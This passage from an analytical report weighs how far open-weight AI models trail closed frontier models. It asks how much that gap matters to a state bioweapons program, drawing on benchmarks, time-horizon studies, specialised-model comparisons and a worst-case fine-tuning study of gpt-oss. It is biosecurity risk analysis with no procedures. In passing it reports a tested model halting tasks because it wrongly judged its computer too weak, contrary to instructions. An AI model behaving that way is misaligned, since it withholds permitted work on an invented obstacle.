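O(t) = F(t − L)

Open-weight models therefore reach a given level L months after closed models do. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 could likely accelerate expert teams working on biological weapons. With a lag of four to eight months, open-weight models should reach Mythos 5's general level between October 2026 and February 2027.

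Raschka's tracker suggests that open-weight models had reached the level of Mythos 5 by early November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model about three months newer than Mythos 5. But the tracker uses a general index, and open-weight models tend to score higher on public tests than on private ones. Nobody has published evidence that K3.1 Pro helps experts in biology as much as Mythos 5 does.

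A longer lag would only delay the help that open-weight models could give a weapons program. If the lag doubled from six months to a year, the program would wait six months longer for a given kind of help. Keeping that help out of open-weight models permanently would require every capable developer to stop publishing models before they reached the necessary level. The lag would then grow by a month every month, but the models already published would remain in circulation.

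### Signs that the lag is changing

One impressive release is weak evidence that the lag is shrinking. The fall from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro is small compared with the variation in Raschka's figures, which put DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B at 71. The figures also measure each lag on the day it was shortest. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro. Better evidence would be several successive open-weight models, from different companies, that match increasingly recent closed models on private tests.

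The causes of the lag may change before test scores do. The first release of a Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would suggest that China's disadvantage in computing power is shrinking, unless American training runs had grown just as much. The time closed developers take to release a finished model would show whether open-weight models are falling further behind the best models that exist, including unreleased ones. If open-weight models fell further behind after American companies made distillation harder, that would be the first real evidence of how much distillation had helped them. K3.1 Pro shows no such effect yet, but it came out only two months after Anthropic introduced new protections with Fable 5.1, and its developer may have collected the training data before then.

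A halt in publication would be the easiest change to see. Transpacifica suggests watching for companies that used to publish their best model and then release it only as a closed service. GLM-5.4 fits that description for now, and whether its weights appear within weeks or not at all will be better evidence than the promise to publish them. Whether companies keep publishing may also depend on the final Chinese rule, especially on whether automatic licensing covers weights that anyone in the world can download.

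## Is the frontier's advantage in knowledge or in reasoning and independent work?

Even if open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, what a weapons program loses by using them depends on what the newer closed models do better. They might be better at recalling facts, such as the temperature at which an enzyme works best. They might be better at reasoning through unfamiliar problems, such as why an experiment failed when every reagent was fresh. Or they might have more agency, the ability to carry out long tasks using tools with little human direction, such as finding data, writing and running an analysis, and revising it when the results look wrong.

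Experts already have much of the knowledge, so better recall helps them less than it helps novices. Suppose a project raises 100 factual questions, of which a novice can answer 20 and an expert 90. An open-weight model can answer 85% of each person's remaining questions, and a frontier model 95%. The novice gets 68 answers from the open-weight model and 76 from the frontier model, while the expert gets 8.5 and 9.5. Both get 89% as many answers from the open-weight model, but the novice loses eight answers by using it and the expert loses one. In practice, the questions an expert can't answer are probably hard for models too, so this example may understate the difference between the models.

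### Knowledge tests and saturation

On tests of biological knowledge, the best models now beat specialists. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The four sets of questions ranged from everyday laboratory troubleshooting to knowledge that only a handful of people have. The later version scored between 52% and 65% on each set and outperformed every specialist who had taken the tests, except one who answered only two questions. On practical virology, it also beat every other model SecureBio had tested, closed or open-weight.

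So experts can still learn facts from a model, especially outside their own specialty. Biologists likewise told Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 fills gaps in neighbouring fields. But the frontier doesn't seem to be advancing quickly in the rarest knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 53% on that test, while GPT-5.2, released about four months earlier, scored 56% on the questions it agreed to answer. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions, which may have inflated its score if those were the harder ones. Still, if closed models have nearly stopped improving in this area, open-weight models have time to catch up.

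Many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between current AI models, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026). The study used item response theory, a method from educational testing that CAISI also uses, to identify what AI can do now that it could not do before. It found that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are also the ones that researchers think are most relevant to real-world risks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly found that all the publicly described biology benchmarks had saturated rapidly, meaning that the best models score near the top of what the test can measure. This includes benchmarks optimised to capture practical laboratory skills.

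The formula CAISI uses shows how saturation hides a difference between models. On an easy task, with a difficulty of −2, two models with abilities of 3 and 4 succeed 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. On a hard task, with a difficulty of 3.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time. If nine-tenths of a benchmark's tasks are easy, the models' average scores differ by less than three points, although one model is far better at the hard tasks, which are the ones an expert is likely to need help with.

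If the newest closed models have improved mainly on hard tasks, an open-weight model some months behind is worse mainly at those tasks. That would support the view that the frontier's advantage is larger for experts than average scores suggest. However, a hard task doesn't necessarily test reasoning. A question may be hard because the answer is obscure, in which case a good library may help as much as a better model.

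The best sign of reasoning in SecureBio's assessment came from about 22 hours of conversations in which three of its biologists questioned the two versions. When one biologist described a set of samples and a research aim, GPT-5.5 proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study, which it could hardly have recalled. It also misread some published papers and defended its false conclusions until the biologist pointed out the error. SecureBio concluded that the model's caution about practical details probably limits what novices gain, but that experienced users may still benefit from its advice on the direction of research.

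### Choosing and operating biological tools

Scientists also use specialised programs, many of them AI models themselves, to analyse and design biological molecules. Another RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), tested whether general models can choose and operate such programs. It compared four closed and three open-weight models, all from February to April 2026. Every model could search the web.

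The first part had 61 questions about which program to use. On the 32 questions that described a function, many models scored at or near 80%, and open-weight and closed models did not differ appreciably. On the 29 questions that described a research goal and left the model to work out which function it required, many scores were between 30% and 70%. The second set had different content, so the drop doesn't measure reasoning alone, but it is what one would expect if the models knew the programs better than they knew how to apply them.

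In the second part, models had to operate two programs without human help, with ten attempts at each version of a task. Most models that did not refuse could do much of the work, but not on every attempt. Failed attempts often followed a sensible plan until a single mistake, such as using incomplete data. One closed model often stopped because it wrongly treated its computer as too weak, contrary to its instructions.

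On one of the tasks, the best open-weight models were not significantly less reliable than the closed ones. Guerra, one of the study's authors, may have been partly referring to this result when she called the two kinds "quite comparable". But Lee and colleagues warn that the task was too basic to reveal a difference in design ability. With only ten attempts, the measured success rate of a model that succeeds 80% of the time has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a difference of ten or twenty points. The comparison is also less informative because two of the strongest closed models refused some of the tasks or were blocked by filters.

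SecureBio's two agentic tests have similar problems. On one, which has three tasks in computational biology and laboratory automation, GPT-5.5 beat the median specialist but not the best earlier models. It reasoned well about biology but sometimes made trivial coding mistakes, such as wrong indentation. On the other, which follows a nine-part protein design workflow, it refused too often for SecureBio to conclude much. GPT-5.5 therefore stood out more on knowledge than on independent work, though that may partly reflect its refusals.

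### How long a task can a model complete?

The best-known measure of agency is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert would take over each. It then fits a curve to the model's results. If t is the human time and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

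where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, only that it completes about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time-horizon estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR had more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but it still had only 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

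METR's tasks also differ from research in several ways. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons on different kinds of valuable work probably vary by several orders of magnitude, so 12 hours in software doesn't imply 12 hours in biology. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project. A scientist who has worked on a problem for years might finish a task METR rates at 12 hours much faster, and so would save less time by delegating it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that, by METR's own account, very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. In laboratory work, a mistake can waste weeks of growth or the last of a sample.

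Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using companies' records of their own work, that the tasks models can complete in that work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These data cover messy work, which is most of the work in a weapons program, though one company's internal tasks, like benchmarks, may not be typical.

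*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. If judgement is the models' greatest weakness, a weapons program would still need experts whether it used a frontier model or an open-weight one.

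### Time horizons of open-weight models

METR has measured few open-weight models. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (METR, March 2025) put DeepSeek-R1 roughly at the level of the September 2024 frontier on general autonomous tasks. On AI research tasks, it did worse than every frontier model except GPT-4o. In June 2025, METR found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models similar to the frontier models of late 2024. As of August 2026, the last open-weight model in METR's log was Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025.

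Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, has fitted its own trend to METR's data. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a lag of about 4.4 months, with the horizon of open models doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. If these rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, which is unlikely because their developers depend partly on copying closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its estimate must depend heavily on models from 2025 because there are so few recent measurements.

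A lag of a few months makes a large difference in horizon. If horizons double every four months, a model four months behind has half the frontier's horizon, and a model eight months behind has a quarter. When the frontier's horizon is 12 hours, an open-weight model four to eight months behind would have a horizon of three to six hours.

Other tests suggest that open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer. AISI found a longer lag for GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks, for example. *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, from The Decoder, reports that the model scores 74.4% on engineering projects that last from hours to dozens of hours, one point behind Claude Opus 4.8, but reaches only half of Opus 4.8's score on even longer tasks. It is also about ten points behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. These are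 mostly the developer's own figures, but a company has little reason to invent results that make its product look bad. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. A weapons program might find a similar weakness if it used a model to interpret lab work.

### Why small errors matter in long tasks

One reason for the pattern may be that small errors add up. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

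chance of completing the task = p^n

A model that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable completes it about 13% of the time. A short test would barely distinguish them. The horizon, meaning the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing, is 69 for the first model and 34 for the second, so doubling the error rate halves the horizon. A closed model with twice the horizon of an open-weight one might therefore be only slightly better at each step.

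This argument for the frontier assumes that nobody intervenes. A scientist who checks the work every ten steps can have the model repeat a faulty stage before it spoils the rest. With perfect checking, the 99% model needs 111 steps on average to finish the task, and the 98% model needs 122. If the scientist checks only at the end and starts again after every failure, the models need about 270 and 750 steps. Regular checks reduce the extra work the weaker model needs, relative to the stronger one, from almost 180% to about 11%.

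Real checks miss some errors. The table shows the chance that the whole task is right when someone checks each ten-step stage, has the model redo any stage they reject, and never rejects good work.

| Share of faulty stages the checker catches | Model with 98% reliability per step | Model with 99% reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 37% |
| Half | 35% | 60% |
| Nine-tenths | 80% | 90% |
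| All | 100% | 100% |

The weaker model succeeds about a third as often as the stronger one without checks, but almost nine-tenths as often with a checker who catches nine-tenths of the faults. Human expertise can therefore make up for some of the weaker model's lesser ability to work independently, and a state program has more expertise than a novice. Lee and colleagues think a diligent person working alongside the models would probably have prevented many of their failures, though they did not test this.

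Working in stages takes up the scientist's time, because ten stages require 11 or 12 checks with either of these models. A frontier model that reached 99.9% reliability per step would complete all 100 steps about 90% of the time, so one check at the end would usually be enough. If a check takes half a day, the frontier model would save the program about a week of an expert's work on each such task. That could matter a lot to a program with few experts, and less to one with many.

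Some errors are also hard to catch by checking work in stages. *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, a blog post by acribbs, cites a benchmark on which agents frequently choose the right tools and produce valid intermediate results, then submit an answer that the data don't support. A scientist who checked only the intermediate results would miss the error. In the laboratory, a fault in a plan may not show until an experiment has run for weeks, so a check can take far longer than half a day.

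### Do errors happen independently?

The calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of failure, whatever happened before. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise. On tasks around the model's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times. Success evidently depends much more on whether the model can do a particular task than on luck.

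Task length also matters less than the formula implies, at least for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 METR tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. With a constant error rate per minute, models would fail a 30-minute task far more often than a 2-minute one. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length again, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

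Models can notice and fix some of their own mistakes, which is one likely reason longer tasks aren't always harder. The 37% and 13% figures are therefore too pessimistic for tasks where errors are easy to spot, as when a program fails to run. When a mistake has no visible effect, the model may carry it through the rest of the task.

Correlated failures weaken another argument for open-weight models. In a forum post, louismegatron proposes that a cheap Chinese model can match an American one by trying each task twice. If attempts are independent, a model with a 50% success rate reaches 1 − 0.5², or 75%, with two attempts, provided someone can recognise which attempt succeeded. But if the model always succeeds at a third of the tasks, always fails at a third and has an even chance on the rest, roughly as METR found for GPT-5, a second attempt raises its success rate from 50% to only 58%, and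 no number of attempts can raise it above 67%.

For a weapons program, the frontier model's advantage then depends on whether the program's scientists can do the steps at which the open-weight model always fails. If they can, they lose only a modest amount of time by doing those few steps themselves and handing the task back to the model. If the steps are difficult for the scientists too, checking and repeating the model's work doesn't help, and a frontier model that can do the steps has an advantage that expertise can't replace. So experts can compensate for a model's weakness at independent work better than for its weakness at reasoning.

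### What this means for experts

The evidence suggests that the frontier's most valuable advantage for experts is in difficult reasoning, followed by long independent work, and that its advantage in recall is small. Most of this evidence comes from software and cybersecurity. In biology, the tests are saturated, too basic or distorted by refusals, and RAND's tool study had no human baselines. The best open-weight models could still reason about biology almost as well as the closed ones.

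The novice trials can't fill this gap, and expert predictions can't safely replace a trial. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that many experts had predicted a larger effect than its laboratory trial found. The best trial with experienced people comes from software. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks in projects that developers already knew well, and the developers took 19% longer with AI. In a 2026 METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI had raised the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times. The tools had improved a great deal in between, but people tend to overestimate such gains, so the survey isn't enough to dismiss the trial's result.

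A direct test would give experienced scientists an unfamiliar but harmless research problem and randomly assign them to work without AI, with the best open-weight model or with a frontier model. Graders would not know which group each scientist was in. The organisers would mainly measure the time to a result that holds up in the laboratory, but would also record how many hours the scientists spent checking and correcting the model. Anthropic's rice exercise came close, but it had no comparison groups and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

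Such a test would need far more people than the six pairs in that exercise. If one scientist commonly takes 1.6 times as long as another on the same problem, the test would need about 80 scientists in each group to detect that the open-weight group is 25% slower. It would need fewer if each scientist worked on several problems with different models. Active Site recruited 153 novices, so a test of this size is feasible, though experts cost more and have less time to spare.

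The organisers could also split each AI group so that half the scientists can only ask the model questions and the other half can let it work with tools. If the frontier model helped more than the open-weight one only when it worked with tools, its advantage would lie in independent work. If its advantage were just as large when it only answered questions, the cause would be knowledge or reasoning. Giving everyone a good reference library and enough time to use it would help distinguish between those two.

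## Can a smaller model trained on private data match a frontier generalist?

A state program can train an open-weight model further on its own field, and it may hold records that no AI company has seen. If this made the model as useful as a frontier one for the program's work, the lag in general capability would hardly matter. Companies and universities have compared specialised models with general ones in finance, medicine, astronomy and software since 2023, and the specialised models have done better less often than one might expect.

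### Four ways to specialise a model

In continued training, developers train an existing model to predict text from one field, word by word, as in its original training. This adds facts and vocabulary but takes a lot of text. In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) describe turning Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, into an astronomy model called AstroSage-70B. They trained it on about 250,000 research papers, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and a collection of textbooks.

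Fine-tuning trains the model on example questions paired with good answers. This teaches the model how to use what it knows, for example to set out an analysis in the form a laboratory wants. Thousands of examples may be enough, but an expert has to write or check them, or another model has to generate them. De Haan and colleagues fine-tuned AstroSage after its continued training, and most of their examples had nothing to do with astronomy.

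Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, can improve reasoning as well as recall, because the model learns which approaches work. This training needs many problems whose answers a computer can check. Software is ideal because automated tests can check a program, but in laboratory science the only reliable check may be an experiment that takes weeks.

The fourth method, retrieval, does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. The collection can be small, and its owner can correct it at any time. But the model receives only the passages the search finds, and it has to interpret them using whatever understanding of the field it already has.

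*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuned models lost some general knowledge and reasoning ability. Developers can limit these losses by mixing ordinary text into the training data, as de Haan and colleagues did. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) reports that an earlier AstroSage with 8 billion parameters kept its general abilities.

Specialist data also seem to help more when they are used early in a model's training than at the end. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) finds that early use helps most in fields far from ordinary web text. Anyone who starts from a downloaded model can't add data that early, because the developer has already done that part of the training.

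### Finance and medicine in 2023

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, reported that the model beat existing models on financial tasks by significant margins. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's model and with small models that other researchers had tuned for a single task each. The table gives some of their results, as scores out of 100.

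| Task | Small model tuned for the task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news and posts | 87.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 |
| Answering a chain of questions about company figures | 61.2 | 43.4 | 76.5 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 95.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 82.7 | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| Working out how names in company filings relate | 56.3 | Not tested | 46.9 |

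GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on every task except finding names, and GPT-4's lead was largest on questions that needed calculation. The small models did best on the last three tasks, but they could do nothing else. The small model that found names scored 82.7 because its training documents closely resembled the test. When its developers trained the same kind of model on general text, that version scored 17.2.

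A study in medicine found a similar result that year. Google's Med-PaLM 2 had set records on medical exams after extensive tuning on medical questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 no medical training and improved only how they asked the questions. For each question, their software found similar ones with known answers and showed GPT-4 explanations it had written for those answers. The software then asked the question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors with this method than the best specialist model had, and it set records on all nine test sets in the study.

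Nori and colleagues worked at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, but they set aside a fifth of the questions until the end to guard against one way of inflating GPT-4's score. Their method used medical data by including solved questions in the prompt instead of training the model on them. Someone with an open-weight model and a set of solved problems could do the same.

These comparisons were uneven because GPT-4 was probably far larger than BloombergGPT. They show that a strong general model can beat a weaker specialised one, but not how much specialising improves a given model. Measuring that requires comparing a specialised model with the model it started from.

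### Recall and reasoning in astronomy

Two very different tests allow this comparison for AstroSage. De Haan and colleagues used 3,846 multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, based on review articles they had kept out of the training data. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) used 204 astronomy olympiad problems, which require the model to work out an answer and explain it. GPT-5 graded these answers and gave half marks for partly correct ones.

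| Model | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, the starting model | 82.5% | 26% |
| AstroSage-70B, the specialist | 89.0% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model | 85.7% | 65% |
| Best closed model in each comparison | 90.3% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) | 71% (GPT-5.5) |

Specialising worked very well for recall, where AstroSage matched GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which appeared months later. On reasoning, it gained about seven points over Llama and remained far behind the frontier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had no special training in astronomy, came out only three months after AstroSage was ready and scored almost twice as high on reasoning. Replacing Llama with this newer model would have raised the reasoning score more than five times as much as specialising did.

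The olympiad problems are public, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave gpt-oss-120b nearly twice AstroSage's score, so the choice of grader doesn't explain the result. Lama and colleagues caution that AstroSage is built on an older model, and that the same training might help a stronger one more. Nobody has tested that in astronomy yet. For now, specialising seems to add mostly knowledge, and experts have the least to gain from that.

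### Medical and coding models in 2026

Some newer medical specialists were built from stronger models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and ranked them by win rate, or how often each one beats the others. Medical tuning usually helped. For example, it raised the win rate of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 46% to 50%. But the best closed model reached 66%.

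The most impressive specialist was Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model with 235 billion parameters. On open-ended tasks it had a win rate of 57%, compared with 52% for Qwen3, the open-weight model it started from, and 64% for GPT-5.2, the best closed model. Specialising closed about two-fifths of the gap with GPT-5.2 and put Baichuan M3 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But on tasks with a definite right answer, it did very slightly worse than Qwen3. AI models graded the open-ended answers, so the gain may partly reflect a style that they scored highly.

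Other medical comparisons are less favourable to specialised models. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), closed models came first, general open-weight models next and specialised medical models last. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) used 4,844 questions from real meetings at which cancer specialists discussed their patients. The best medical model, with 70 billion parameters, only matched a general model with 14 billion. The questions depended on the details of each case, so general medical knowledge didn't help much.

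*MEDSYN* (2026) found an exception in heart and lung medicine, where specialised models got 64% of diagnoses right, closed models 60% and much larger general open-weight models 46%. But the study covered eight branches of medicine, so a four-point lead in one of them could easily be luck.

Cursor, which makes programming software, had more success. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 further on code, then using reinforcement learning on a large set of programming tasks. The resulting model scored 73.7% on a public test of fixing software bugs and 61.7% on another of working at a computer's command line. Cursor measured these results itself and calls them comparable to those of the best systems of the time. If the measurements are right, a specialised version of an open-weight model matched the frontier in a field where closed developers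 were also trying hard.

Composer 2 is itself a large model, built on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Its success also depended on conditions that are rare outside software. Cursor's engineers could generate tasks in bulk, have a computer check the results, and train the model in a copy of the setting where customers would use it. A biology laboratory would have to run thousands of experiments to produce the training rewards. It could use a simulation instead, but the model would then learn to score well in the simulation, including where the simulation is wrong.

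### When does the specialist win?

Specialised models do best at narrow tasks that stay the same, like sorting headlines. They also do well when the facts they need are rare in public text, because a general model had little chance to learn them.

Stable methods matter too, because a specialist model starts to become outdated as soon as its training ends. Warner and colleagues left most older medical models out of their comparison because they considered them severely outdated. They did include Baichuan-M2, which had already fallen slightly behind a newer general model of similar size on tasks with definite answers. To keep its advantage, a team has to repeat the training whenever a much better starting model appears. If each round takes three months and the new open-weight model was six months behind the frontier at release, the specialist is nine months behind in general ability when it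 is first used.

Any large research program has narrow, stable tasks, such as sorting old documents or extracting figures from routine reports. An untuned open-weight model can probably do many of these already. Training it on private data would then help mainly with tasks it already does well, and less with the unfamiliar problems where a frontier model has its largest advantage.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

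Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous specialisation could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with skilled AI engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They compared the tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the leading open-weight models at the time.

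The tuned model performed worse overall than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" level. It added little to what other open-weight models offered in biology, and Wallace and colleagues say this contributed to the decision to release it. They didn't tune the other open-weight models the same way, so those may have been capable of more than the comparison suggests.

This is reassuring about novices but is weak evidence about states. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A model can fall below that level because novices can't use its advice, but still save an expert a good deal of time. In fact, within months scientists at Los Alamos came to depend on o3, the model that gpt-oss failed to match.

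Although the OpenAI engineers who played the adversary in the study are as good as any government's, they also lacked a weapons program's records and its scientists to judge the model's answers. It is uncertain whether these would have made much difference, and the astronomy results suggest they would have improved the model's knowledge more than its reasoning.

Open-weight models have also improved a lot since then. When Wallace and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was already treating its new closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. With a lag of four to eight months, open-weight models would have matched that system's general level between late 2025 and early 2026, even without tuning. The study's conclusion therefore applies to an open-weight model from August 2025, and developers of newer models can't rely on it.

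### Biological design models

Some specialised models in biology, called biological design models, learn from the sequences of DNA, RNA or proteins, or from the shapes of molecules, and produce a sequence or a structure instead of text. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Other models propose new sequences that should have a desired property, such as heat resistance in an industrial enzyme.

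A specialist design model often beats a general language model at this kind of work because the task is narrow and the data are unlike ordinary text. But a design model can't read a paper, plan a project or suggest why an experiment failed, and someone still has to make and test its designs. Test scores for the two kinds of model therefore can't be compared, and neither kind can replace the other.

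Academic groups often publish design models openly so that other scientists can check and extend their work. A state that loses access to a frontier language model can still download these design models. It loses the frontier model's help in choosing them, running them and interpreting the results, but RAND's tool tests suggest that an open-weight model can supply some of that help.

A frontier model may also be better at building small specialised models. Mythos 5 did this very well in Dyno Therapeutics' test with RNA sequences. If open-weight models are much worse at this, withholding the frontier model also slows development of specialised tools. But a finished small predictive model runs without the language model used to build it.

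### What are private records worth?

The best argument for a state's specialised model is that it would have unique training data. Secret programs publish almost nothing, so no frontier model can have learned from a weapons program's own results. A record of why a method failed twenty years ago could save a team from spending months on it again.

Bloomberg's experience suggests that private archives are smaller than they seem. The company had collected financial documents for four decades, but about four-fifths of its 363 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of financial training text came from the web. News and analysis by Bloomberg's own staff supplied 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of all the training text. Wu and colleagues don't report how much the staff-written text helped, but the whole collection did not keep BloombergGPT ahead of GPT-4.

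A weapons program's archive is probably much smaller still. If it holds 10,000 reports of about 15 pages, or 10,000 tokens, each, it contains 100 million tokens, about a fiftieth of what Bloomberg's staff had written. AstroSage was trained on 25 times as many papers as this archive has reports. A collection this small is unlikely to change a large model's general understanding of a field.

Private data may still be useful as reference material. *MedMeta* (2026) compared Google's medical model MedGemma with the general Gemma at drawing conclusions from medical studies. When the models had to rely on memory, AI graders rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher. When both received source material, neither the AI graders nor human experts found a significant difference. If this holds elsewhere, a state could get most of the value of a private archive by giving a general model the documents,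 without training on them.

The documents may be poor. Old reports can be illegible or incomplete, and they often leave out details that everyone in the laboratory knew at the time. Staff under pressure to meet a plan may have recorded successes that never happened. A scientist from the original team could spot some of these problems, but a model has no way to identify the unreliable reports and may repeat a false result as confidently as a true one.

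Secrecy makes these problems worse. A program that hides its purpose from most of its staff, as Biopreparat did, also keeps its departments from reading one another's reports. Someone would have to collect the reports before a model could use them. A model trained on all of them could reveal one department's secrets to another, because anything it learned may appear in its answers to any user. A security service might therefore forbid such a model or restrict it to a few senior people, who do the least laboratory work. If the model instead retrieves reports when a user asks a question, the software can check which ones that user may read, but then most scientists get only what their own department already had.

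Good records don't necessarily reduce the time a program loses without the frontier model, but they can if the program has to choose one model for everything and can't show the records to a foreign company. In the earlier invented example, a 60-month program takes 52 months with an open-weight model and 48 with a frontier model. If an open-weight model can save two more months by searching the records on the program's own machines, the program takes 50 months with that model and still 48 with the frontier one. The open-weight model then saves 83% as much time as the frontier model, up from 67%, and denial delays the program by two months instead of four.

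But a program with access to both models could search its records with the open-weight model and use the frontier model for the rest of its work, finishing in 46 months. Without the frontier model it would need 50, so denial would still delay it by four months, and the open share would be only 71%. Private data make the open-weight model a better substitute for the frontier model only to the extent that the frontier model would have helped with the same work.

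## What does it take to run a large open-weight model offline?

A program that wants an open-weight model to search its secret records has to run the model on machines it controls. The best of these models are now very large, but published engineering figures suggest that hardware is a minor obstacle to asking a model questions. It is a serious obstacle to running many agents or training a new model. A state that can't get the hardware it needs gains little from downloading a model, so controls on chips could limit the use of open-weight models even though nobody can recall them.

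### Memory for the weights

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, normally that of accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The weights take up

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often publish a version of a model with 4 bits per parameter instead of the 16 commonly used in training. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives 1.05 trillion parameters for the French company's largest open-weight model, so its weights take up 525 GB at 4 bits. Those of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.4 TB.

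Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, because they also store scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The 4-bit file for Mistral Large 4 is about 610 GB, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives its 4-bit size as 626 GB, compared with 550 GB by the formula. Ergo's 16-bit file is 2.22 TB, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

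A common server has eight accelerators with 141 GB of memory each, for a total of 1,128 GB. Mistral Large 4 fits when stored at 4 bits per weight and leaves over 500 GB free. Kimi K3 does not fit, so it needs two of these servers or a newer one. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 lists a compatible server whose accelerators each have about twice as much memory.

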